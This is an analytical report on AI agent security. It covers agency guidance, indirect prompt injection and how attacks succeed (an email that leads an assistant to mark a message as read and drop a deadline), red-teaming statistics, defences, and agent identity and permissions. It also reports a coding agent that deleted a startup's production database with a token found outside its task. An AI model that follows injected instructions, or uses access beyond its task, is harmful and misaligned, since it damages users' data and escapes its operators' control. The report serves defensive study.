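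In another appendix item, the agencies tell organisations to use only components that the owner "fully understands", including any outside effects they may have. Elsewhere in the guide, the agencies say that an agent's decisions can be opaque and that complex models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee. Nobody fully understands an LLM in that sense, so a strict reading of the item would rule out every agent the guide covers. The item makes more sense as a requirement to understand what the agent can access and change, which an organisation can establish without knowing how the model makes its decisions.

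Two of the agencies have since added to the guide. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported in August that the NCSC was calling for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. In *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, ASD's ACSC announced advice on the software around the model.

### Part of cyber security, or a separate discipline

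In the guide, the agencies describe securing agents as "more challenging than traditional digital systems". They also tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. These positions are compatible but hard to combine in practice. If agents break the assumptions behind a framework, an organisation may complete every check in it and wrongly conclude that its agent is secure.

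The guide provides much of the case for the first claim. The agencies accept that rules designed to govern people do not always work for agents, that fixed permission checks often miss the context of a decision, and that existing threat catalogues may leave out attacks unique to agents. They also say that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If test results are not dependable, an organisation can hardly rely on its usual practice of testing a product before deployment.

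Their main argument for the second claim, which the earlier guidance also makes, is that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. Information also passes constantly between an agent and the systems around it, so a team responsible for AI alone might see only part of an attack.

Lai and Spring made a similar case in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA in August 2023. They argued that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input or simply break into the server, which attackers already know how to do. Weaknesses specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Lai and Spring accepted that some of these weaknesses would remain after an organisation had applied all the standard practices.

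Their examples were image classifiers, and the argument is weaker for agents. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that attackers on agents often need no deep technical knowledge, because simple prompting can be enough to cause harmful tool use. When an attacker can achieve by email what would otherwise require a break-in, an organisation has less reason to leave the weaknesses specific to AI until last.

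People who want AI security to be a separate discipline often argue from history. daily.dev's *Why AI Security Is Emerging as the Fourth Pillar of Cybersecurity* summarises an article that places AI security beside the protection of devices, networks and cloud services. According to the article, each earlier shift in computing produced a new specialism, and the existing ones were not designed for agents that work at machine speed. This comparison supports treating AI security as a specialism within cyber security rather than as a separate discipline, since cloud security has its own experts and products but remains part of cyber security.

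*SoK* (2025), a survey of 87 papers on trust and permissions in LLM agents, makes a technical version of the argument. It calls fixed access controls "structurally incapable" of governing such agents and proposes permissions that change with the agent's uncertainty and the origin of its data. The criticism of fixed controls goes too far, because a rule that denies an agent access to a file works however the agent behaves. Fixed rules work less well when the agent needs the access but might misuse it.

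A commentary in SecurityWeek also objects to a separate discipline for AI security. It argues that vendors already sell AI-specific products for monitoring, detection and governance, and that each new tool adds friction. It favours treating an agent as an identity, like an employee's account, whose access the organisation already knows how to manage.

NIST describes the risks of AI as distinct from those of traditional software, but it is adapting its existing catalogue of controls to them, as Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*. NIST asked the public about agent security in January 2026. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need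 adapting. People who answer such requests choose to do so, and many have products or research to promote, so the responses are evidence of expert opinion more than of the facts.

Almost everybody accepts that securing agents requires special expertise. The disagreement is mostly about who should be responsible for an agent's security, and whether a company should start from its existing controls or from a new set.

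### The agent that deleted the firewall logs

One of the guide's scenarios is a good test of both claims. A company uses an agent to install security patches on its devices and gives it broad write access to their file systems. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. Investigators then have no record of the network traffic the insider may have wanted to hide.

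The scenario is invented, but ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions a real case in which an agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds.

Established security practice would have protected the logs. The company could have isolated the agent so that it could not write to them, as the agencies recommend, or checked whether the person making the request had the right to delete them. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The company could have taken all of these measures without knowing why the model complied, which supports the agencies' advice to treat agent security as part of cyber security.

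The agencies nonetheless classify the scenario under behaviour rather than privilege. A reader who took that label literally might try to fix the problem by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, but neither would remove the excessive access.

The scenario also shows why an agent is harder to secure. An ordinary patch installer with the same broad access would not have deleted the logs, because it has no function for doing so and cannot take requests in plain English. To delete them, the insider would have had to find a flaw in the installer or steal an administrator's password. A company can leave an ordinary program with too much access for years without harm, but anyone who can send an agent a message can try to use every permission it holds.

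If someone gets an AI agent to delete logs by asking it to "clean up", there is no faulty line of code to correct afterwards. "Clean up" is a normal phrase in computer maintenance, and a filter that looked for "delete the logs" would miss it. The agent might refuse the same request the next day, so a successful test would prove little.

An agent that installs patches with full administrative rights could remove a restriction protecting the log files on the same machine, because a patch can replace the part of the operating system that enforces it. It is safer to send a copy of the logs to a separate server that the agent cannot reach, a precaution companies already take against human intruders.

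The case is harder if the agent has a good reason to delete logs, for example because old ones have filled the disk and left no room for the patch. A rule against deleting logs would then block legitimate work, but a general permission to delete them would let the insider succeed. The right decision depends on the purpose of the request and the history behind it, both of which *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) lists among the things conventional permissions ignore. A more exact rule can help, such as one that lets the agent delete only logs that are more than 90 days old and already copied elsewhere. For requests that no such rule covers, the agencies rely on human approval, which takes time and works only if the approver notices when the logs have nothing to do with the patch.

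## Prompt injection: instructions and data in one channel

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text where an agent will fetch it while working for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the agent, whereas the insider who got the firewall logs deleted had to send it a request.

### From an email to an unauthorised tool call

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built 41 situations of this kind for a public competition. In one of them, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack goes through these steps:

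1. The harness puts the user's request into the model's context, along with the system prompt and a description of the available tools.
2. The model responds with a call to the email tool. The harness runs the call and gets back the latest messages, one of which came from the attacker.
3. The harness adds the messages to the context. It may label them as a tool result, but the model receives the label and the messages as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.
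4. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. The attacker's message contains wording that resembles an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read. If the wording works, the model produces a tool call that does so.
5. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the agent may use it. Both are true, so it runs the call with the user's credentials, and the mail server receives what looks like a normal request from the user.
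6. The model writes its summary and leaves out the deadline, as the attacker also wanted.

The attacker needed no password and no flaw in the mail server. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a *confused deputy*, meaning a trusted program with high privileges that somebody without them tricks into using them. (Because the agent followed somebody's instructions, the US agencies do not count such an action as a "control incident", a term they reserve for what an agent does uninstructed.)

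The last step makes the attack hard to notice. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it. The manipulation would show in the record of tool calls, but they consider such records too long and complex for most users to check.

Indirect injections also tend to work better than direct ones, in which the attacker types the text into the chat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attempts to make an agent reveal confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when the text arrived through outside data and 7.8% when it came directly from the user.

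### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Many security professionals recognise this pattern from *SQL injection*, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A poorly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then add their own command, for example one that reads every customer's record.

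Programmers prevent this with *parameterised queries*. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer called ...", and supplies the name separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the gap as a name, even if it is a valid command.

In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, warns against the comparison. He argues that a language model does not separate commands from data as a database does, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model has no built-in way to treat that sentence only as something to assess.

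David C therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He advises them to reduce the chance of an attack and limit the damage by design. When an LLM can use tools, they should assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to those tools.

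His argument shows that the separation between instructions and data is not built into the model. Experiments are needed to find out how well a model can learn that separation from training.

### The NIST hijacking tests

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its initial experiments on agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* on 17 January 2025. The tested agent used an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The model was then among those that best resisted such attacks.

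CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions to carry out a malicious one. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

The staff repaired some faults in the framework and added malicious tasks with more serious consequences. In one, the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. In others, it sends all the user's cloud files to a stranger or emails a personalised phishing message to everyone the user is due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to carry out tasks of each kind.

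CAISI then developed new attacks with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote the attacks using a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside, so that an attack could not succeed merely by fitting the cases it was written for. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know the target's environment in detail.

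Both measurements used the same model. The 11% figure mainly reflected its resistance to attacks already in circulation, so it is a poor guide to how the model would fare against an attacker who studies it first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the percentages do not describe current products, but the same gap between old and new attacks appears in later tests.

Dziemian and colleagues paid people to invent new attacks instead of relying on old ones. Their competition attracted 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model, and that more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

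The competition gave participants some advantages over a real attacker, because they could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for an attack that has one turn to work. They also warn that a low rate can still matter when an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day.

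### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can send one email can usually send several. If each of 25 independent attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

CAISI measured how often attacks succeeded on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts, the average rose to only 80%, although success would have been practically certain well before then if each attempt had an independent 57% chance.

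The formula fails because the chance of success varies from task to task. An attack may work nearly every time on one task and almost never on another, where repeating it achieves little. If the attack had succeeded at least 10% of the time on every task, the average success rate after 25 attempts would have been about 93% or higher, so on some tasks it must have succeeded much less than 10% of the time.

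Later results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan, which also hosted the competition. Strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

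An attacker can also use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared two automated attackers with the same number of queries. One made separate attempts, while the other could see the model's responses and revise its text. The second succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest with many queries.

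In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes while searching for an attack. Against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the agents succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full limit of 320. The last 170 queries therefore added 21 successes, a higher rate than in the first 150.

An operator cannot calculate the risk of a persistent attack from a single-attempt score, because the estimate may be too high if the attacker keeps repeating a failed approach and too low if the attacker learns. Failed attempts also carry a risk for the attacker because, as David C points out, unusual failed tool calls can alert a defender before an attack succeeds.

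### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to rank sources of instructions. In this *instruction hierarchy*, the developer's system prompt outranks the user's request, and both outrank anything in a tool result. The ranking is only a learned behavior, so the model may fail to follow it on a new input.

The training examples must include effective attacks, and people cannot write enough of them. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against defending models that were training at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an injection succeeded. A defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it could not do well just by refusing to act. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

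In an exercise that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also withstood the human attacks from the 2025 competition. It did less well on difficult attacks and types of task that OpenAI had deliberately held back, where its rate of resisting attacks ranged from above 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

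In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on its safety tests, Anthropic compares several companies' models on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the results. The table shows some of them alongside results from Kurakin and colleagues.

| Model | Source of the result | Attacker's success with fewer attempts | Attacker's success with more attempts |
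|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% (1 attempt) | 2.0% (15 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% (1 attempt) | 5.5% (15 attempts) |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | – | 16.5% (15 attempts) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% (15 attempts) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues | 13% (150 queries) | 34% (320 queries) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kurakin and colleagues | 66% (150 queries) | 90% (320 queries) |
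| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Kurakin and colleagues | 95% (150 queries) | 99% (320 queries) |

The two groups of results are not comparable, so the table does not show that Opus 5 is safer than Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers far more queries and switched off the defences that Google normally runs around its Gemini models. They also chose harmless goals, such as recording someone's pulse during a tutoring task. A model may refuse to steal a password because it detects theft, even if it has treated the injected instruction as legitimate. To resist an attack with a harmless goal, it has to detect that the instruction came from an untrusted source.

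Even results for the same model can seem to conflict. OpenAI's figure of less than 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average over attempts, while the 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison counts a success if any of 15 attempts works, so both can be correct. It is harder to explain why the previous model, GPT-5.5, scored nearly the same in Anthropic's comparison, at 20.8%, when OpenAI's own exercise had shown steady improvement from one model to the next.

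Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round.

A low average success rate can also hide a kind of attack that works often. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models use to draft compliance records. The attacks succeeded an average of 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o, and more than 83% against three small open-weight models. Four kinds of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 no more than 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked considerably more often.

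The clearest drawback of this defence is the computing power it needs. Training GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in documents may also ignore instructions its user wants it to follow, such as the set-up steps in a software manual. Wallace and colleagues therefore test for excessive refusal as well as for successful attacks.

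### Filters and labels

A filter checks retrieved text before it reaches the agent's model and removes or blocks anything suspicious. The simplest kind looks for known phrases. David C advises against relying on it, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. Better filters use a second model to classify the text, but attackers can evade that model too.

Developers can also leave the text in place and mark it as outside material, for instance by enclosing it in tags. David C includes this among the techniques that make an injection harder. However, the model may disregard the marks, as it may the tool-result label in the email example.

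Extra safeguards can make attacks less likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09% of single attempts. Kurakin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's public service, with all its external defences active. An openly available attack program succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6, with at most 25 queries per scenario.

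These figures depend on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attackers who could adapt to them, partly through a competition with cash prizes. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences whose original tests had shown success rates near zero. Those tests had used fixed attacks written before the defences existed.

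Filters inconvenience users when they block legitimate text, such as a manager's email full of instructions or a security bulletin that quotes an injection to warn about it. A filter that blocked every email would stop every attack by email, so a filter's detection rate is of little use unless the developer also publishes its false positive rate. Each check also adds some delay and expense.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

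Training and filters are meant to stop the model from being deceived. David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do after the model has been deceived. He describes work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach.

The design uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan, which is a short program listing the tool calls to make. The second processes the untrusted text but has no tools, and it can only return values, such as a date or a name, for the plan to use. Conventional software runs the plan and checks each call against rules about where information may go. In effect, the design works like a parameterised query, with the plan as the command and the retrieved text supplying only values.

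Under this design, the email assistant's plan would be to fetch the messages, judge how urgent each is, and list the urgent ones. The plan has no step that marks a message as read, and an email cannot add one, whatever text it contains.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The average loss is modest, but it is likely to be concentrated in the tasks for which people most want an agent. If a user asks an agent to fix the problem described in an error message, nobody can write the full plan before reading the message. The designer must then either have the agent refuse the task or let untrusted text influence its next action.

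David C also recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to read the user's files, so an agent that has just read the email should not have that right either. The rule is easy to understand but greatly limits what an agent can do, because an assistant that reads mail from strangers could do very little with it. Whether the rule is practical depends largely on how finely an organisation can divide an agent's permissions.

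Neither design protects the content of the model's output. The attacker's email could still make the second model report that the contract deadline is not urgent. The designer can reduce this risk by having the model read each message separately, so that one message cannot affect the assessment of another. This would not help in the recruiter's system, because the CV with the hidden sentence is the one the model has to score.

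### Whether the flaw is permanent

The optimistic case rests on recent results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. VentureBeat had described the previous model, Opus 4.8, as much more vulnerable in browsers than in coding tools without safeguards. If developers can make this much progress from one model to the next, prompt injection might become too rare to matter, even without a formal barrier between instructions and data.

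A result of zero in 129 does not rule out successful attacks. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers also do not choose their targets at random. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 2.0% of attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model, so The Decoder's headline applies at most to browsers.

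Several developers expect the problem to last. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Companies that sell agents have some interest in lowering expectations, but they would also have a strong incentive to announce a solution if they had one.

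The best experimental support for their view comes from tests that vary the attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used one of Google's smaller Flash models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through 150 queries. When they used Argon to attack itself, the attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios. A model that seems secure today may therefore be vulnerable to attackers who use next year's models. Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks which had defeated the most resistant model in their competition worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. This suggests a weakness in how developers commonly train models to follow instructions, which one company cannot simply patch.

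All this gives organisations good reason to plan as if the flaw were permanent, although it does not prove that every future kind of model will have it. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both conclude that training alone is not a sufficient defence. The history of SQL injection is another reason for caution. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the first descriptions, even though programmers could prevent them completely. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

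Designers can limit the damage from prompt injection when they know in advance which actions a task requires. An email assistant that only lists urgent messages does not need permission to delete them, and without that permission it cannot delete them even if every injection succeeds. Restricting actions works less well for an agent that must decide what to do from what it reads, and it hardly works at all when the model's task is to judge the text. If a model scores CVs, a candidate who hides a sentence in theirs may still get an interview, even if the model has no access to tools. Where the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice.

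## Permissions, identity and delegated authority

An attacker who deceives an agent can use its permissions, so the damage depends largely on what people have already allowed the agent to do, on whose behalf and for how long.

### The procurement agent

To illustrate the problem, ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a company that uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.

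Suppose an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in an agent's workflow, such as a currency converter. The converter holds nothing worth stealing, but the attacker can use it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent carries out these requests under its own authority, which makes it a confused deputy and lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

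The audit logs look legitimate because the company authorised this agent to approve payments. They correctly record which account acted, but not who originated the request or whether that person had any right to make it, so investigators are slow to notice the fraud.

Least privilege would have limited the damage at several points. A currency converter only needs to receive an amount and return a number, so it should have no way to start a payment. The company could also have prevented any single agent from both changing a contract and making payments under it. The agencies recommend dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as planning, reading and acting.

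### How agents end up with too much access

Agents tend to get more permissions than their jobs require, which the agencies call *scope creep*. It often begins at the design stage, such as when an email assistant gets write access to every inbox in the company. An agent may also inherit a role that someone set up for another purpose. Nobody notices the extra permissions while the agent behaves well. The problem can also spread between agents. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can affect A.

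Another failure is to check permissions only once, when the system starts. In a second scenario from the guide, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on the approvals it saved at start-up, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the company has not properly separated its agents, the attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

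Many agents identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that a program sends to an online service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, points out that the key does not prove who is using it. Anyone who obtains it can call the service, usually with broad access, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If several agents share one key, the service cannot tell them apart, and canceling the key to stop one agent cuts off the others too.

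A stolen key lets an attacker impersonate an agent. Intrusion detection software usually learns what normal activity looks like, so it may not flag actions that appear to come from a trusted agent.

Agents can also impersonate people. Many users give an agent their password, or run it on a laptop under their own account, so the agent's actions appear in the logs as the user's. This is especially hard to prevent with consumers, because a shop cannot control the agents its customers use and may be unable to tell an agent from a person. NIST reports that the standards body FIDO is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but that this work is at an early stage.

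### Delegation as an intersection

When somebody gives an agent a task, the safe rule is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task would each permit:

what the agent may do = the user's rights ∩ the agent's grant ∩ the task's scope

The symbol ∩ (intersection) means the permissions that all three sets have in common. The formula, which does not appear in the guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, combines their advice to limit an agent to its role, limit its privileges to the task, and prevent users from exploiting it to gain permissions they lack.

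Suppose a developer can read and change 40 code repositories, which makes 80 permissions if reading and changing are counted separately. The company has given its coding agent permission to read five of these repositories, and the developer asks the agent to explain a fault in one of the five. The task requires permission to read that one repository, which is the only permission common to the developer's access, the agent's grant and the task.

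Now suppose that an attacker has hidden an injection in that repository and it takes control of the model. What the attacker gains depends on which limits the surrounding software enforces:

| Limits enforced | Repositories the attacker can read | Repositories the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rights only (the agent inherits them) | 40 | 40 |
| The user's rights ∩ the agent's grant | 5 | 0 |
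| The user's rights ∩ the agent's grant ∩ the task's scope | 1 | 0 |

An agent that inherits the developer's rights has 80 times as many permissions as it needs to explain the fault. The attacker could use them to copy all the code or plant a backdoor in an unrelated product.

The formula includes the user's rights because some users, unlike this developer, cannot do everything the agent can. A trainee, for example, may be allowed to read only two of the agent's five repositories. If the software ignored the trainee's rights, the trainee could have the agent summarise the other three, making the agent a confused deputy. Under the full rule, the intersection for that request is empty, so the software refuses it.

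The rule also applies to chains of agents, so a handover can reduce authority but never increase it. If the coding agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the intersection then includes the second agent's grant. The second agent may have access to 200 repositories for other jobs, but on this one it can read only the repository that the developer asked about.

The task's scope is the hardest part to establish. A company can look up the user's rights and the agent's grant in its records, but the task is usually stated in ordinary language. The user or conventional software should set the scope before the agent reads any untrusted content, because a prompt injection could otherwise widen it.

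The agent may then find that the fault originates in a second repository, outside the scope. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". One answer is to have the agent stop and request the extra access, but users who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

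### Giving an agent its own identity

A service can apply the intersection rule only if it knows which user, agent and task a request belongs to. A borrowed password identifies only the user. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore want developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. In the repository example, a system built largely from existing standards could work like this:

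1. When the agent starts, the company's identity system checks that it is running the expected code and gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity. The framework SPIFFE sets out how to issue such identities to running programs.
2. The developer logs in through OpenID Connect, a standard way to confirm who a user is.
3. The agent asks the company's authorisation server for access. The server works out the intersection and issues a *token*, a signed digital pass, under the standard OAuth 2.0. The token names the developer, the agent, the repository and the permitted action, and expires after ten minutes.
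4. The agent sends the token with its request to the repository service. The request may travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data, which uses OAuth for authorisation.
5. Before it runs each call, the service checks that the token is genuine, current and intended for that service. It also asks a central policy system whether the call is still allowed.
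6. The service logs the action under both names, so that an investigator can see that the agent acted for the developer.

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but until it expires, an ordinary token works for anyone who has it. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes the caller prove with each request that it also holds a particular secret key, so a thief can't use the token alone. DPoP does not help against prompt injection, because the attacker tricks the agent, which holds the right key, into making the request itself.

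The central check in step 5 is needed because a token is itself a saved decision. If the company discovers an attack two minutes after issuing a ten-minute token, the policy system can block the remaining calls immediately. But the check makes every call slightly slower, and an outage of the policy system can stop all the agents that depend on it.

The agencies also recommend a registry of approved agents. Services refuse any agent or key that is not in it, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison can reveal a forgotten trial agent whose keys still work.

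Chains of agents are harder to handle. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can let one party act for another, but does not fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls on agent C. By then, the record of who started the task and what limits apply may be incomplete. The Transaction Tokens specification is meant to carry this information along the chain and narrow the authority at each step. ASD's ACSC and its partners would also forbid agents to change their own privileges. They would let an agent delegate without specific approval only if the delegation had an expiry time and the system recorded who had granted what to whom.

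Many organisations cannot yet do all this. A working group of the OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind OpenID Connect, told NIST that agent systems need fine-grained answers from identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". A company can issue the ten-minute token in the example only if its repository service accepts permissions for a single repository. If the service offers only full access or none, the authorisation server may compute the right intersection of permissions but be unable to issue a token limited to it.

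### NIST's identity project

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 through NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products. They propose applying existing identity standards to agents, including all the standards in the example. They also consider SCIM, which could create and withdraw an agent's identity across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which can change permissions in response to events.

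The paper's three possible use cases are agents that help staff with everyday office work, agents that analyse or respond to security threats, and agents that help to write, test and release software. Organisations already automate much of their software delivery, and the project would examine how to grant and enforce permissions when an agent takes part. The intersection rule would suggest giving separate identities to the agent that writes a change and the agent that releases it, so that a single injection could not put unreviewed code into service.

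Booth and colleagues limit the initial work to agents inside an organisation, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the project will not at first help a shop that cannot tell whether it is dealing with a customer or a customer's agent.

They also ask how to decide whether a user may see information that an agent has combined from many places, a question that points to a gap in the intersection rule. For example, an employee might have the right to read each of several documents about office space, travel and recruitment. Even if every individual permission is correct, an agent that reads them all together could deduce that the company plans to close a site, which the employee has no right to know.

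NIST received more than 600 responses to the concept paper, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October 2026, it published ten design principles that draw on those responses. The principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

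The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Conventional, deterministic software outside the model should make the access decision. On this view, an organisation needs least privilege, properly recorded delegation and this separation together to prevent a confused deputy.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to test them in demonstrations for companies and consumers, and then publish a practice guide with worked examples. NIST invites comments on a rolling basis through the project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

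*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from a separate NIST effort, recommends how government agencies and cloud providers should protect tokens, check that they are valid and revoke them. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026. This matters for agents because an attacker who steals the key that signs tokens can forge one for any user or agent, however carefully the company has limited each agent's access.

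KPMG's *NIST, CISA draft protections for tokens and assertions* lists steps that organisations could take before the NIST and CISA draft is finalised, such as making an inventory of signing keys and reviewing the restrictions that tie each token to its intended service. According to KPMG, guidance tailored to AI agents is still to come, so the draft is not specific to them.

### The PocketOS deletion

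An agent took nine seconds to wipe the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* relays the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it found that its credentials did not match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It apparently took the volume for part of the staging environment, a separate copy of the system that developers use for testing.

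The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token allowed every operation in Railway's API, including deletion. Crane said that nothing had warned him of this. Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

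Railway does not dispute the central facts. On the company's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Railway's API carried out the request because it was properly authenticated, as it would have for a person or an automated program.

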